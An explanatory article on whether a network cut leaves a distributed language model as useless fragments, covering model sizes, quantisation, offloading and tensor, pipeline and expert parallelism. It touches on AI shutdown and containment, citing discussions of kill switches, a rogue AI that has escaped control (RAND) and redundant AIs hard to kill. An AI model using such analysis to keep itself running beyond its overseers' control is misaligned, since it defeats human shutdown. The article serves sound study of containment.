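# Whether cutting the network breaks a distributed AI system into useless parts

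## How one AI model runs on many computers

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers and a procedure for multiplying them. The list is often too long to fit in one processor's memory, so operators split it across several processors, which pass intermediate results to one another over fast links while they work on an answer. Training, the process that produces the numbers, takes even more machines. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a cluster of 2,048 processors, eight to a server.

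If a model works only while many machines exchange results, one might infer that cutting the links between them would leave only useless pieces. This inference matters as much to people who must keep an AI system running through an outage as to those who may need to stop one. To judge it, we need to know what each machine holds and what the machines send each other.

### One token, from input to output

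Engineers call a model's learned numbers weights. Training sets them, and ordinary use does not change them. The model as trained needs all of them to run. Most of the weights are in layers, which are blocks of arithmetic that run one after another.

Meta's LLaMA 2-13B, a model from 2023, is small enough to work through by hand. It has 13 billion weights, nearly all of them in 40 layers, according to "All About Transformer Inference", a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 26 gigabytes (GB), or a little over 0.6 GB per layer.

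Suppose a user types "Tokyo is", an example from the engineering blog post *What happens if the GPU crashes while answering your ChatGPT request*. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. LLaMA 2-13B contains a table with a row of 5,120 numbers for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The software looks up the row for "is" and feeds it into layer 1.

The layer processes the row in two steps, attention and feed-forward. In the attention step, it multiplies the row by several matrices of weights to get three new rows, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far and blends their values according to how well they match, which is how "Tokyo" affects what happens to "is". The feed-forward step multiplies the result by larger matrices, which hold about two thirds of the model's weights. The layer then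 passes a new row of 5,120 numbers to layer 2.

These intermediate numbers are called activations. Each layer passes about 10 KB of them to the next for one token, far less than the 26 GB of weights that transform them. After layer 40, a final table turns the 5,120 numbers into 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, such as "the". It then feeds "the" back in as input and repeats the process until the text reads "Tokyo is the capital of Japan".

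The layers run in strict order. Layer 2 has no input until layer 1 finishes, and the pass for the next token cannot begin until layer 40 has finished with the current one. In ordinary operation, then, a missing layer holds up every later layer and all the tokens that follow.

Each pass needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Computing them afresh every time would waste a great deal of work, so the system stores them in an attention cache, also called a KV cache. How To Scale Your Model gives its size as

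2 × bytes per number × size of a head × number of key-value heads × layers × tokens

where a head is one of the parallel slices into which the model divides its attention step, and the 2 stands for keys plus values. For LLaMA 2-13B this comes to 2 × 2 × 128 × 40 × 40, or about 0.8 megabytes per token, and 6.7 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens. Four such conversations take up more memory than the model itself. Later models economise. LLaMA 3-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, according to How To Scale Your Model, but only 8 key-value heads, and by the same formula it needs about 0.33 megabytes per token despite being five times as large.

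Losing the cache is much less serious than losing the weights, because a system that still has the text and the weights can rebuild the cache by processing the text again. *What happens if the GPU crashes while answering your ChatGPT request* reports that replaying a log of Microsoft Azure requests took 253 minutes without failures and 277 minutes when one request in ten failed and had to start over. Recovering lost weights requires either another copy or training the model again.

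### From the accelerator to the wide-area link

An accelerator is the processor that does a model's arithmetic, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), and it stores weights in its own fast memory. Several accelerators make up a server, servers fill a rack, racks fill a data centre, and wide-area links connect data centres. The table gives speeds in terabytes per second (TB/s) at levels up to the data centre, using NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack now in full production, as the example. The last row adds an ordinary internet connection for comparison.

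| Level | Example | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | one Rubin GPU reading its own 288 GB of memory | 19.2 TB/s |
| Server | a tray of 4 GPUs, over NVIDIA's NVLink | 3 TB/s per GPU |
| Rack | 72 GPUs, also over NVLink | 3 TB/s per GPU, 216 TB/s in all |
| Data centre | about 40,000 GPUs on a 100-megawatt site, over InfiniBand or Ethernet | 0.45 TB/s per GPU |
| Wide-area link | one gigabit connection, counting both directions | 0.00025 TB/s for the whole connection |

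In this rack the server boundary makes no difference to speed, since NVLink reaches all 72 GPUs. In older clusters the drop comes sooner. DeepSeek's cluster had NVLink inside each eight-GPU server and the slower InfiniBand from server to server, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes. The previous NVIDIA generation had the same ordering at roughly half the speeds: StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists about 8 TB/s for its memory and 1.8 TB/s for NVLink. (The Rubin figures in that article, from the launch, are higher than the ones NVIDIA lists today.)

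Bandwidth falls most steeply at the edge of the site. A single GPU's share of the data-centre network carries 1,800 times as much as a gigabit connection. Companies that lease or own fibre get far more than a gigabit, so the table's last row shows what an ordinary office might have, not a technical limit.

Delay, the time before even a tiny message arrives, follows a different pattern, hardly growing within a data centre but increasing sharply over long distances. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives the delay for a 64-byte message as 3.33 microseconds over NVLink inside a server, 2.8 to 3.7 over InfiniBand, and 3.6 to 5.6 over RoCE, a cheaper technique that uses Ethernet. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond, so covering 1,000 kilometres takes 5 milliseconds each way. That is more than a thousand times the InfiniBand delay, and faster equipment cannot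 reduce it.

For a single conversation, network delay usually matters more than bandwidth. Sending the 10 kilobytes of activations for one token over the data-centre network takes about a twentieth of a microsecond, after a delay of about 3 microseconds. On a gigabit line 1,000 kilometres long, sending them takes about 80 microseconds and travel takes 5,000. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* likewise observes that delay dominates network time when a model generates text fast. Bandwidth matters more for a long prompt. The activations for 8,192 tokens come to about 80 megabytes, which would take two thirds of a second to send over the gigabit line.

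A slow link therefore does not by itself rule out running one model across two sites. Much depends on how often each token has to cross the link, which depends on whether the operator divides the model inside each layer (tensor parallelism), between layers (pipeline parallelism), or by spreading specialised sub-networks over many accelerators (expert parallelism).

### Shards, copies, instances and fragments

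The 40-layer model could be stored across five machines. Machines A and C each hold layers 1 to 20, and machines B and D each hold layers 21 to 40. Machine E is a storage server that has the complete weights on its disk but does not run any of the layers.

A copy is a complete set of weights, wherever it is stored. There are three copies here: one split across A and B, one split across C and D, and one on E's disk. A shard is one machine's share of a copy, such as the part A holds. An instance is a group of machines that together run a copy. A and B form one instance, C and D form another, and E belongs to none.

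A network cut, which computer scientists call a partition, is the loss of every link between two groups of machines that each keep running. The machines on one side, with everything stored on them, make up a fragment. A fragment in this sense may or may not be complete. Suppose a cut separates A and B from C, D and E. Each fragment contains a working instance of the model, and users who can still reach one may notice nothing.

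If the cut separates the same five machines into A and C on one side and B, D and E on the other, both instances stop at once, although no machine has broken. A and C each hold only the first half of the model. B and D each hold only the second half, but they can still reach E's disk. Once one of them has loaded layers 1 to 20 from that disk, assuming it has enough memory to hold them, that fragment can run the model again.

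A network cut destroys nothing, whereas a machine that loses power loses everything in its fast memory, including its shard and its part of the attention cache. From the other side of the cut, though, the two look the same. *What happens if the GPU crashes while answering your ChatGPT request* describes DéjàVu, a system that Strati and colleagues presented in 2024 to keep models running through failures. Its GPUs send regular "heartbeat" messages to a central controller, which treats a GPU as faulty if its heartbeats stop for long enough. After a network cut, the controller would therefore write off working GPUs that could go on computing out of its reach. A "down" status on the controller's screen shows only that messages have stopped arriving.

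### The inference in four premises

In these terms the inference runs as follows.

1. The model does not fit on one computer.
2. An incomplete model cannot do the work.
3. The cut separates parts that need each other, not whole copies.
4. The cut-off side cannot restore what it lacks.

Therefore only useless parts remain.

The word "only" makes this a claim about every fragment, so a single fragment with a complete copy of the model and enough machines to run it would refute the claim. The third premise also does not follow from the first. In the example above, each instance needs two machines, so the model does not fit on one, but the first of the two cuts leaves both instances whole.

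"Useless" also needs a definition, because people use it for three different outcomes. A fragment may have stopped for good, meaning it cannot run the model and has no way to get the missing weights. It may have stopped until someone or something repairs it, as with B, D and E after the second cut. Or it may still be working, only slower or worse than before. The full-strength inference requires every fragment to have stopped for good. Premise 2 is meant to rule out fragments that keep working, and premise 4 those that recover. Someone who only needs the system to stop for ten minutes can accept a much weaker result than someone who wants to shut it down permanently.

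People voice parts of this argument more often than the whole. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) states the first premise, or something close to it. The article says that companies can turn off individual servers, but that really strong AI systems run across multiple computers, and "There's no single plug to pull." Axios draws nearly the opposite conclusion from this, that a system on many machines is hard to switch off, and does not claim that the parts would be useless if separated. Which conclusion holds in a given case depends on whether the machines hold whole copies of the model or shards of one, a distinction the article does not draw.

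In the forum post *Why AIs will be impossible for us to kill*, funkervogt imagines an AI whose mind runs on ten computers in ten buildings, each doing a tenth of the processing and storing a tenth of the memory. Without backups, a cut between the buildings would look fatal. The post then adds ten backup computers, each of which copies its partner once an hour and takes over if contact is lost. This contradicts premise 4. The example is a thought experiment based on the film *Terminator 3*, not a description of a real system, but it shows that adding backups can be enough to change the answer.

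Some specialists assume that premise 3 is false. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers shutting down the global internet to fight an AI that has escaped human control. The shutdown would be meant to keep the AI from replicating further and from coordinating its existing instances. That aim makes sense only if each instance can keep running without the internet, and Vermeer never relies on the shutdown to make the instances stop working.

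The source closest to the conclusion that cutting the network leaves useless parts is a design proposal, Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*. Goertzel wants to build an AI network whose most dangerous capability exists only while the whole network is live. The component that chooses each next step of reasoning would be stored as encrypted shares on many machines, which would compute each choice jointly without ever assembling the component in readable form. A detached group of machines could still do ordinary reasoning but not the dangerous part. The design is meant to protect against people who copy a piece of the network and run it for their own ends, and Goertzel describes the mathematics as barely begun. It relies on cryptography because spreading a system over many machines does not by itself provide this protection. Goertzel writes that his design would leave "no model file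 to steal", whereas an ordinary language model has such a file, and anyone who holds all of it has a complete copy.

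## When a model is too large for one computer

Premise 1 is the easiest of the four to check with a pencil. A model fits on a computer if the computer's memory can hold

number of weights × bytes per weight + attention cache

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a convenient example because anyone can download its weights. It has 1.05 trillion of them, according to Mistral (2026). They take up 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, 1.05 terabytes at 8 bits, and 0.53 terabytes at 4 bits.

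The published files are somewhat larger. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) puts the official 8-bit version at over 1 TB and the official 4-bit version at about 610 GB. Part of the reason is that a "4-bit" file stores some weights at higher precision. For the model's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, NVIDIA describes a recipe that compresses only the weights of the experts, the sub-networks that a mixture-of-experts model chooses from for each token. The other weights stay at higher precision, and the file also stores scaling factors for the compressed ones.

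With only one user, the attention cache is small compared with the model's weights. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, an online memory calculator, gives 2.75 GB for the cache for a text of about 8,000 tokens and 1,334 GB for that model's weights at 16 bits. At the same rate, a text that filled the model's 256,000-token window would need 88 GB of cache.

The table shows how many copies of Large 4 would fit in each of four sizes of machine if no memory is set aside for the cache. The H200 is an older NVIDIA GPU with 141 GB of memory, and the Rubin GPU has 288 GB. The desktop is the August 2026 M5 Ultra version of Apple's Mac Studio, which comes with up to 512 GB, according to the software company Pinggy.

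| Machine | Memory | 16-bit (2.1 TB) | 8-bit (1.05 TB) | 4-bit (0.61 TB) | 2-bit (0.30 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 0.51 TB | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Server with eight H200s | 1.13 TB | 0 | 1, barely | 1 | 3 |
| Eight Rubin GPUs | 2.3 TB | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 20.7 TB | 9 | 19 | 33 | 69 |

So premise 1 is true of Large 4 at 16 bits on a server with H200s, but not at 16 bits on eight Rubin GPUs or at 2 bits on a desktop. This also explains why buyers get such different advice. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) calls for an eight-GPU server with over 1 TB of GPU memory, about what the 8-bit version needs. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that, for the 4-bit version, Mistral asks for four NVIDIA B200 or B300 GPUs.

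Some open models are larger. According to Pinggy, the official file of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is 1.56 TB even at about 4 bits per weight. That is too large for eight H200s, but it would fit on eight Rubin GPUs. Outsiders can't calculate the size of the leading closed models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many weights their models have. At 8 bits per weight, a model would need more than 20 trillion weights, about twenty times as many as Large 4, to exceed the memory of a single NVL72 rack.

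### Storing weights in fewer bits

Training usually produces weights of about 16 bits each, and software can round them to fewer bits afterwards. A simple 4-bit scheme works on small blocks of weights. For example, a block might contain the four weights 0.42, −0.13, 0.07 and −0.35. The software divides the largest by 7 to get a scale of 0.06, then divides every weight by that scale and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives 7, −2, 1 and −6. Whole numbers from −7 to 7 fit into 4 bits. The file stores these four numbers and the scale. When the model runs, the accelerator multiplies each number by the scale and gets 0.42, −0.12, 0.06 and −0.36, which are close to the original weights.

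Fewer bits make the steps between values coarser. Eight bits allow 256 values, 4 bits allow 16, and 2 bits allow 4. The software uses more bits for the weights that matter most, so the format names are only approximate. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed models, calls the smallest version of Large 4 in its guide *Mistral Large 4* "1-bit", but that version takes up 233 GB, or about 1.8 bits per weight.

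Unsloth, which made the compressed versions, claims that rounding to 1 bit keeps 91% of the original's "top-1 accuracy", which scores the model's first choice of token, and that a 2-bit version of 378 GB keeps 95%. Lautier found no public measurement of the loss. Losing a few per cent on single tokens could matter more in a long piece of work, where later steps build on earlier ones, than in a short answer. Rounding to 8 bits is much less of a concern, since Mistral itself publishes Large 4 in that form.

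For the purposes of a network cut, a compressed copy is still complete, because it contains every weight at lower precision. A shard contains only some of the weights, at full precision, and compressing it cannot recover the rest. Making a 2-bit copy requires access to all the weights, so a fragment that has lost half of them cannot produce one.

### What counts as one computer

Unsloth says its smallest version of Large 4 should fit in 256 GB of memory, and suggests either one Mac Studio or a pair of DGX Sparks, which are small desktop machines from NVIDIA. The Mac runs the whole model on one computer. It is expensive (the 256 GB unit in Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis* cost €16,329), but it weighs 3.6 kilograms and stands on a desk. The Sparks hold the same weights split between two machines, joined by a cable that someone could unplug. Premise 1 is therefore true for the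 Sparks but false for the Mac, even though the model is the same.

The NVL72 rack is harder to classify. Its 72 GPUs sit in 18 trays of four, and each tray is a separate server. The rack is therefore 18 computers if each server counts as one, but a single computer if the test is how fast the parts exchange data, since NVLink connects all 72 GPUs at the same speed.

Neither definition suits every case. After a network cut, how much memory counts as one computer's depends on which machines can still reach each other. If someone unplugs the fibre to the site or switches off the data centre's own network, the rack stays whole, and its 20.7 TB count as one computer's memory. If a fault disables the NVLink switches as well, the rack splits into eighteen pieces with 1.15 TB each.

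Even one of those trays can hold a 4-bit copy of Large 4. But if the operator has spread a single copy evenly over the rack, each tray holds only an eighteenth of it.

### Too large to run, or too large to run fast

Accelerator memory is the fastest place for weights, but software can also keep them in the computer's ordinary memory (RAM) or on its disk, and move them to the accelerator one or a few layers at a time, just before the accelerator uses them. With this technique, called offloading, a single cheap GPU can run a very large model if the RAM or disk can hold it.

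The price is time, because the weights have to make the journey again for each new token. Dividing size by speed gives the shortest time possible:

seconds per token ≥ gigabytes read per token ÷ gigabytes per second

Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) calculated this for OPT-175B in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*. OPT-175B is a dense model, which means it uses all its weights for every token. Its 175 billion weights take up 350 GB at 16 bits, and the link between RAM and GPU carried 31.5 GB per second. Each token therefore took at least 11 seconds, even assuming the GPU's arithmetic took no time. A 500-word answer, or roughly 670 tokens, would take two hours.

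For anyone who wanted to chat with such a model but had no server to run it on, this was a good argument for splitting it over several machines. Borzunov and colleagues went on to build Petals, which does so over the internet. They also point out that offloading works well for processing many texts at once, because each time a computer loads the weights, it can use them for every text. A computer working on a hundred short texts would produce about nine tokens a second in total, although each text would still advance by only one token every 11 seconds.

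Newer computers can hold larger models. By Pinggy's figures, the 512 GB Mac Studio could hold all 350 GB in memory and read it at 1.2 TB per second, so reading the whole model once for each token would take about 0.3 seconds.

The design of the models has made a bigger difference. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that Large 4 sends each token through 4 of its 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Each token therefore uses 52 billion of the model's 1.05 trillion weights, or 5%. At 4 bits, that is around 30 GB of the 610 GB file. Sending 30 GB over the link in the OPT example takes about one second, compared with 19 for the whole file. Reading the 30 GB from a disk at 7 GB per second takes a little over four seconds.

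All the other weights still have to be accessible because the next token may go to different experts, as Spider's Web also notes. The saving mostly disappears while the model processes a prompt. If tokens went to experts evenly and at random, a 100-token prompt would leave any given expert unused with a probability of (1 − 4/128)^100, or about 4%. The computer would have to load nearly the whole model to process the prompt before it could start answering.

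A team at Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, ran Large 4 on a single Mac with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory. Spider's Web reports a speed of about 15 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. The M3 Ultra reads its memory at 819 GB per second, so by the formula even a file that filled all 512 GB would allow about 32 tokens per second. The measured speed was less than half of that. The formula gives only an upper limit, because it counts the time for the memory transfer and nothing else.

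Longer texts slow the model further. Hardware Corner's 2025 *Llama 4 Scout & Maverick Benchmarks on Mac* lists DeepSeek-V3 at about 5.8 tokens per second on an M3 Ultra with about 16,000 tokens already in context.

Whether these speeds are good enough depends on how soon the output is needed. Writing 100,000 tokens takes just under two hours at 15 tokens per second and nearly 13 days at 11 seconds per token. The second machine is far too slow for conversation, but it can still finish a task that has no deadline, so cutting the network would not stop the system from doing that kind of work.

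### Machines used and machines needed

A trillion-weight model can run on a desktop, yet AI companies fill halls with GPUs to run theirs. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, is a useful example of this gap because its size and layout are public. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with TARRAGON* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek's deployment as 40 servers with 320 GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, stating that the model "required at least 320 GPUs" for decoding, the phase in which it generates text.

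"Required" is too strong, because Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, ran DeepSeek-V3 on 80 accelerators themselves. Mistral Large 3 is almost the same size, with 675 billion weights, and Mistral says it runs at 8 bits on one server of H200s or B200s. At 4 bits, four B200s are enough, according to *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*, a set-up page for vLLM, a widely used program that runs models. DeepSeek's GPUs had only 80 GB each, so its 8-bit weights would have needed two servers, or 16 GPUs, which is a twentieth of the number it used.

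The other 304 are there to serve many people cheaply. When an accelerator generates text for one user, it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory and very little on arithmetic. Once it has fetched a weight, it can apply that weight to the tokens of a hundred users in hardly more time than it needs for one. Operators therefore process requests in batches.

A mixture of experts needs especially large batches. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, so an average expert processes one token in 32. (The ratio is the same for Large 4, which uses 4 of 128.) To give each expert 64 tokens, the system has to process 64 × 32 = 2,048 tokens at once, one from each of 2,048 conversations. Every conversation needs its own attention cache, which ApX puts at 2.75 GB for 8,000 tokens of Large 3. At that size, the caches would take up 5.6 TB, several times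 as much as the weights. DeepSeek's caches are smaller, but with thousands of users they still fill the memory, and the operator adds GPUs to hold them.

Operators accept a higher risk of failure when they split a model across many servers. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if each server is up 99.5% of the time, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of 40 is down at any given moment. In many systems, the failure of one worker process forces the whole job to restart, so an operator who cared only about keeping the model running would use fewer machines.

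Axios's remark that really strong AI systems run across multiple computers thus describes how many machines they use, which is little evidence of how many they need. A fragment cut off from its thousands of customers no longer needs memory for their conversations, so a few of its servers may be enough to run the model for the users it can still reach.

A part of the system that is cut off from the rest still needs the model's weights to run it. If a cut divides DeepSeek's 320 GPUs into two halves of 160, each half has 12.8 TB of accelerator memory, enough for nineteen copies of the model at 8 bits, but may not hold one complete copy. Which weights each half holds depends on how the operator divided the model among the GPUs.

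## Three ways of dividing a model, and what each part lacks

If a network cut split DeepSeek's GPUs in half, each half might have a slice of every layer (tensor parallelism), all of some layers (pipeline parallelism), or every layer with some of its experts missing (expert parallelism). The method also determines how much data the machines must exchange for each token, and so how far apart they can be.

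### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) described a way to do this with little communication. The method is easiest to follow in a toy feed-forward step with two numbers per token instead of thousands. The step multiplies the token's row x by a matrix A, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. The function here turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone.

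```
x = (2, 1)      A = | 1   3 |      B = | 1   2 |
                    | 4  -5 |          | 3  -4 |
```

On a single machine, x times A is (2×1 + 1×4, 2×3 − 1×5) = (6, 1). Neither number is negative, so the function leaves them unchanged. Multiplying by B gives 6 × (1, 2) + 1 × (3, −4) = (9, 8), which is the output of the step.

To use two machines, the operator splits A by columns and B by rows. Machine 1 gets the first column of A and the first row of B, machine 2 gets the second column and the second row, and both get x. Machine 1 calculates 2×1 + 1×4 = 6 and then 6 × (1, 2) = (6, 12). Machine 2 calculates 2×3 − 1×5 = 1 and then 1 × (3, −4) = (3, −4). Each result is only part of the output, so the machines have to send each other their results and add them, which gives (9, 8). Engineers call this step an all-reduce.

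Splitting A by rows would require an extra exchange between the machines. Machine 1 would compute 2 × (1, 3) = (2, 6) and machine 2 would compute 1 × (4, −5). If each applied the function straight away, the −5 would become 0, and the two results would add up to (6, 6) instead of (6, 1). The machines would therefore have to add their numbers before applying the function, and add again after multiplying by B.

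The attention step works in much the same way. Each machine takes some of the heads, calculates their queries, keys and values, and stores the keys and values in its part of the attention cache. It then multiplies its heads' results by its rows of a final matrix, and the machines add up the products. So each layer needs two exchanges between machines, one after attention and one after the feed-forward step.

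If two machines run LLaMA 2-13B like this, each holds 13 GB of weights, half of each of the 40 layers. After a network cut, neither can finish even the first layer. In the toy example, machine 1 has (6, 12) where the correct result is (9, 8), and it cannot work out the missing (3, −4). A program could pass (6, 12) on to the next step anyway, but it would no longer be running the trained model. Each machine's attention cache is also incomplete, because it covers the whole conversation but holds keys and values only for that machine's own heads. Shoeybi and colleagues split the vocabulary table too, so each machine can look up only half of the tokens.

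Tensor parallelism produces a lot of traffic. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, give a formula for training, which runs each layer forwards and then backwards. Generating text needs only the forward half, which comes to

4 × h × (t − 1) / t numbers per token, per layer, per GPU

where h is the length of the token's row and t is the number of GPUs that share each layer. With LLaMA 3-70B (80 layers, rows of 8,192 numbers) on two GPUs, each GPU sends 33 KB per layer, or 2.6 megabytes for every token. On eight GPUs, each sends 4.6 megabytes.

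For this reason, Narayanan and colleagues advise using tensor parallelism only among the GPUs in one server, and dividing the model between layers when it needs more than one server. In their experiments, poor combinations of the two methods cut training speed by up to half, even with fast links between servers. *Canzona* (2026), a paper on training software, still describes tensor parallelism as typically staying within a server. By the same reasoning, tensor parallelism could extend to all 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack.

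### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism keeps each layer whole and gives each machine a group of consecutive layers, called a stage. With LLaMA 2-13B on two machines, the first holds the vocabulary table and layers 1 to 20, and the second holds layers 21 to 40 and the final table that turns activations into scores. For each token, the first machine sends the second a row of 5,120 numbers, or about 10 KB. The second machine picks the next token and sends back its number in the vocabulary, which takes a few bytes. The next pass then begins.

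After a cut, the first machine can still read the user's text and compute correct activations up to layer 20, but it has no output stage to turn them into words. The second machine has the output stage but no longer receives layer 20's activations, which layer 21 was trained to take as input, and it cannot produce them itself. Each machine also has the attention cache for its own layers only.

In Petals, the internet-based system of Borzunov and colleagues, the user's own computer holds the model's input and output tables, and volunteers' servers hold only layers. For the model BLOOM-176B, the tables make up less than 3% of the weights. A user who loses contact with the servers still has both ends of the model but none of the layers between them.

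The missing layers can also be scattered through the model. To reduce idle time in training, Narayanan and colleagues give each GPU several short runs of layers instead of one long one. With 16 layers on four GPUs, the first might hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the second layers 3, 4, 11 and 12. A cut between the first two GPUs and the last two would leave one side with layers 1 to 4 and 9 to 12. Before the cut, each token would cross that link three times on its way through the model (after layers 4, 8 and 12), compared with once if each GPU held one long run.

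Whatever the arrangement, only one token's activations cross each boundary during generation. Borzunov and colleagues put them at 24 KiB (about 25 KB) for models with rows of 12,288 numbers, such as OPT-175B, and Petals halves this by rounding the numbers to 8 bits before sending them. Recent designs can need more. According to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Flash passes four parallel rows of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, which comes to 33 KB at two bytes per number. DeepSeek's report on the model family, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), notes that this design increases the traffic between pipeline stages. Even so, 33 KB is about an eightieth of what each of two GPUs would send per token under tensor parallelism in LLaMA 3-70B.

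Borzunov and colleagues measured how slow links affect a pipeline. They ran BLOOM-176B on three servers, each with one NVIDIA A100 GPU from 2020, and slowed the network between them.

| Network between the three servers | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| No network: all three GPUs in one server, over NVLink | 2.46 |
| 1 gigabit per second, round trip under 5 ms | 1.71 |
| 100 megabits per second, round trip under 5 ms | 1.66 |
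| 100 megabits per second, round trip 100 ms | 1.23 |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth made the system only 3% slower, but the longer delay slowed it by a quarter. In the last row a token takes 0.21 seconds longer than in the row above. That is close to the 0.2 seconds expected from four one-way trips of 50 ms: from the user's computer to the first server, on to the second, on to the third, and back. More stages mean more trips, so the same delay slowed the model more when the team ran it on twelve virtual servers, from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens per second. The team also ran it on 14 real servers in Europe and North America, connected by ordinary internet lines, and got 0.83 tokens per second.

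A pipeline's drawback is that its stages take turns. While machine 2 works on a token, machine 1 has no work for that conversation until the next token begins. Operators fill the gaps with other users' requests.

### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, where experts replace the single feed-forward step in most layers. A small component called the router scores every expert in the layer against each token's row and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight that the router derives from the scores.

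Suppose a layer has 256 experts spread over 32 GPUs, eight on each, and the router selects two experts per token. For one token, it selects expert 5, on GPU 1, with a weight of 0.6, and expert 200, on GPU 25, with a weight of 0.4. The GPU handling the conversation sends the token's row to both GPUs, a step called dispatch. GPUs 1 and 25 run their experts and send the results back to the GPU handling the conversation, which adds 0.6 times expert 5's result to 0.4 times expert 200's. Engineers call this second step combine.

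As Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *Communicate the Change*, describe the usual arrangement, each GPU holds its share of the experts from every layer, plus a full set of everything else: the attention weights, the routers and the vocabulary tables. Each conversation belongs to one GPU, which keeps its attention cache and runs all its attention steps. Every mixture-of-experts layer therefore needs two rounds of communication per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, which makes 116 rounds. (It also has a few ordinary layers at the start.)

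Liu and colleagues calculate the traffic between servers as

2 × bytes per number × row length × layers × other servers reached

per token. With rows of 7,168 numbers at two bytes each, 58 layers, and experts spread over four servers so that each token has to reach the three others, DeepSeek-V3 sends about 5 megabytes for each token. A single pipeline boundary in the same model would carry 14 KB.

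After a cut, each side has complete attention steps, routers and tables, and it keeps the full attention cache for the conversations on its own GPUs. It lacks some of the experts in every layer. Real DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of its 256 experts for each token. If a cut removes half of them, and the router chooses evenly and independently, each selected expert has a one-in-two chance of being on the right side. The chance that all eight are there is (1/2)^8, or about 0.4%. (It is slightly lower, 0.35%, if one takes into account that the router never picks the same expert twice.)

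That is the chance for a single layer. Over 58 layers, a token needs 464 expert results, of which about 232 would be out of reach, and the chance of getting all 464 is about one in 10^140. Even a small loss affects nearly every token. If only one of the 32 GPUs drops out, the chance that all of a token's experts are reachable is 78% in any one layer, but only about one in 2.5 million across all 58.

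Real routers use some experts more than others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes duplicating the busiest experts to balance the load, which would be pointless if all experts were equally busy. The damage to a fragment therefore depends on which experts it has lost as well as how many. The basic result still holds, because hardly any token will be routed only to experts that the fragment still has.

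The software determines what happens next. In many systems, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the GPU waits for all the selected experts before it starts the next layer, so one missing answer stalls the conversation indefinitely. A program can instead make the router skip missing experts and choose the next best ones, which Li and colleagues tested for small losses of experts. The system can then process text from input to output again, but with a different set of experts. In *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system in this state as no longer executing the intended model.

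An expert-parallel fragment is still more complete than half a pipeline, because it can turn text into activations and activations into text, and it has something to run in every layer. Experiments are needed to determine whether its output is any good.

### How far apart the machines can be

Because the layers run in strict order, the time spent waiting on the network for each token is at least the number of exchanges times the delay of each. An 80-layer model under tensor parallelism makes 160 exchanges per token. If each takes 100 ms, about the delay one might expect between continents, a single token takes 16 seconds. The same model in four pipeline stages has three boundaries and needs 0.3 seconds. (Sending the chosen token back to the first stage adds another 0.1.)

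| Division | Exchanges per token | Inside a data centre (3 microseconds each) | 1,000 km of fibre (5 ms each) | Between continents (100 ms each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, 80 layers | 160 | 0.5 ms | 0.8 s | 16 s |
| Expert, 58 layers | 116 | 0.35 ms | 0.6 s | 11.6 s |
| Pipeline, 4 stages | 3 | 0.01 ms | 0.015 s | 0.3 s |

These figures exclude computing time and assume that every exchange crosses the long link. Based on the last column, a 500-word answer would involve three hours of waiting with tensor parallelism and just over three minutes with the pipeline.

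Long prompts add a bandwidth problem, because the machines have to exchange activations for thousands of tokens at once. If two GPUs joined by a gigabit line process a prompt of 8,192 tokens with LLaMA 3-70B, tensor parallelism requires each GPU to send 21 gigabytes, which takes almost three minutes. With a pipeline, the first GPU sends 134 megabytes, which takes about a second.

Expert parallelism is nearly as demanding. On 128 GPUs running DeepSeek-V3, dispatch and combine took about 60% of the time for each layer, and still took 32% when the GPUs computed while data was in transit, according to measurements by the AI company Perplexity that Liu and colleagues cite. *DeepSeek-V4*, however, describes a method that processes the experts in small groups. While one group computes, the GPUs send the previous group's results and receive the next group's tokens. DeepSeek found that communication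 takes less time than computation in each layer, so the method can hide all the communication if the network is fast enough.

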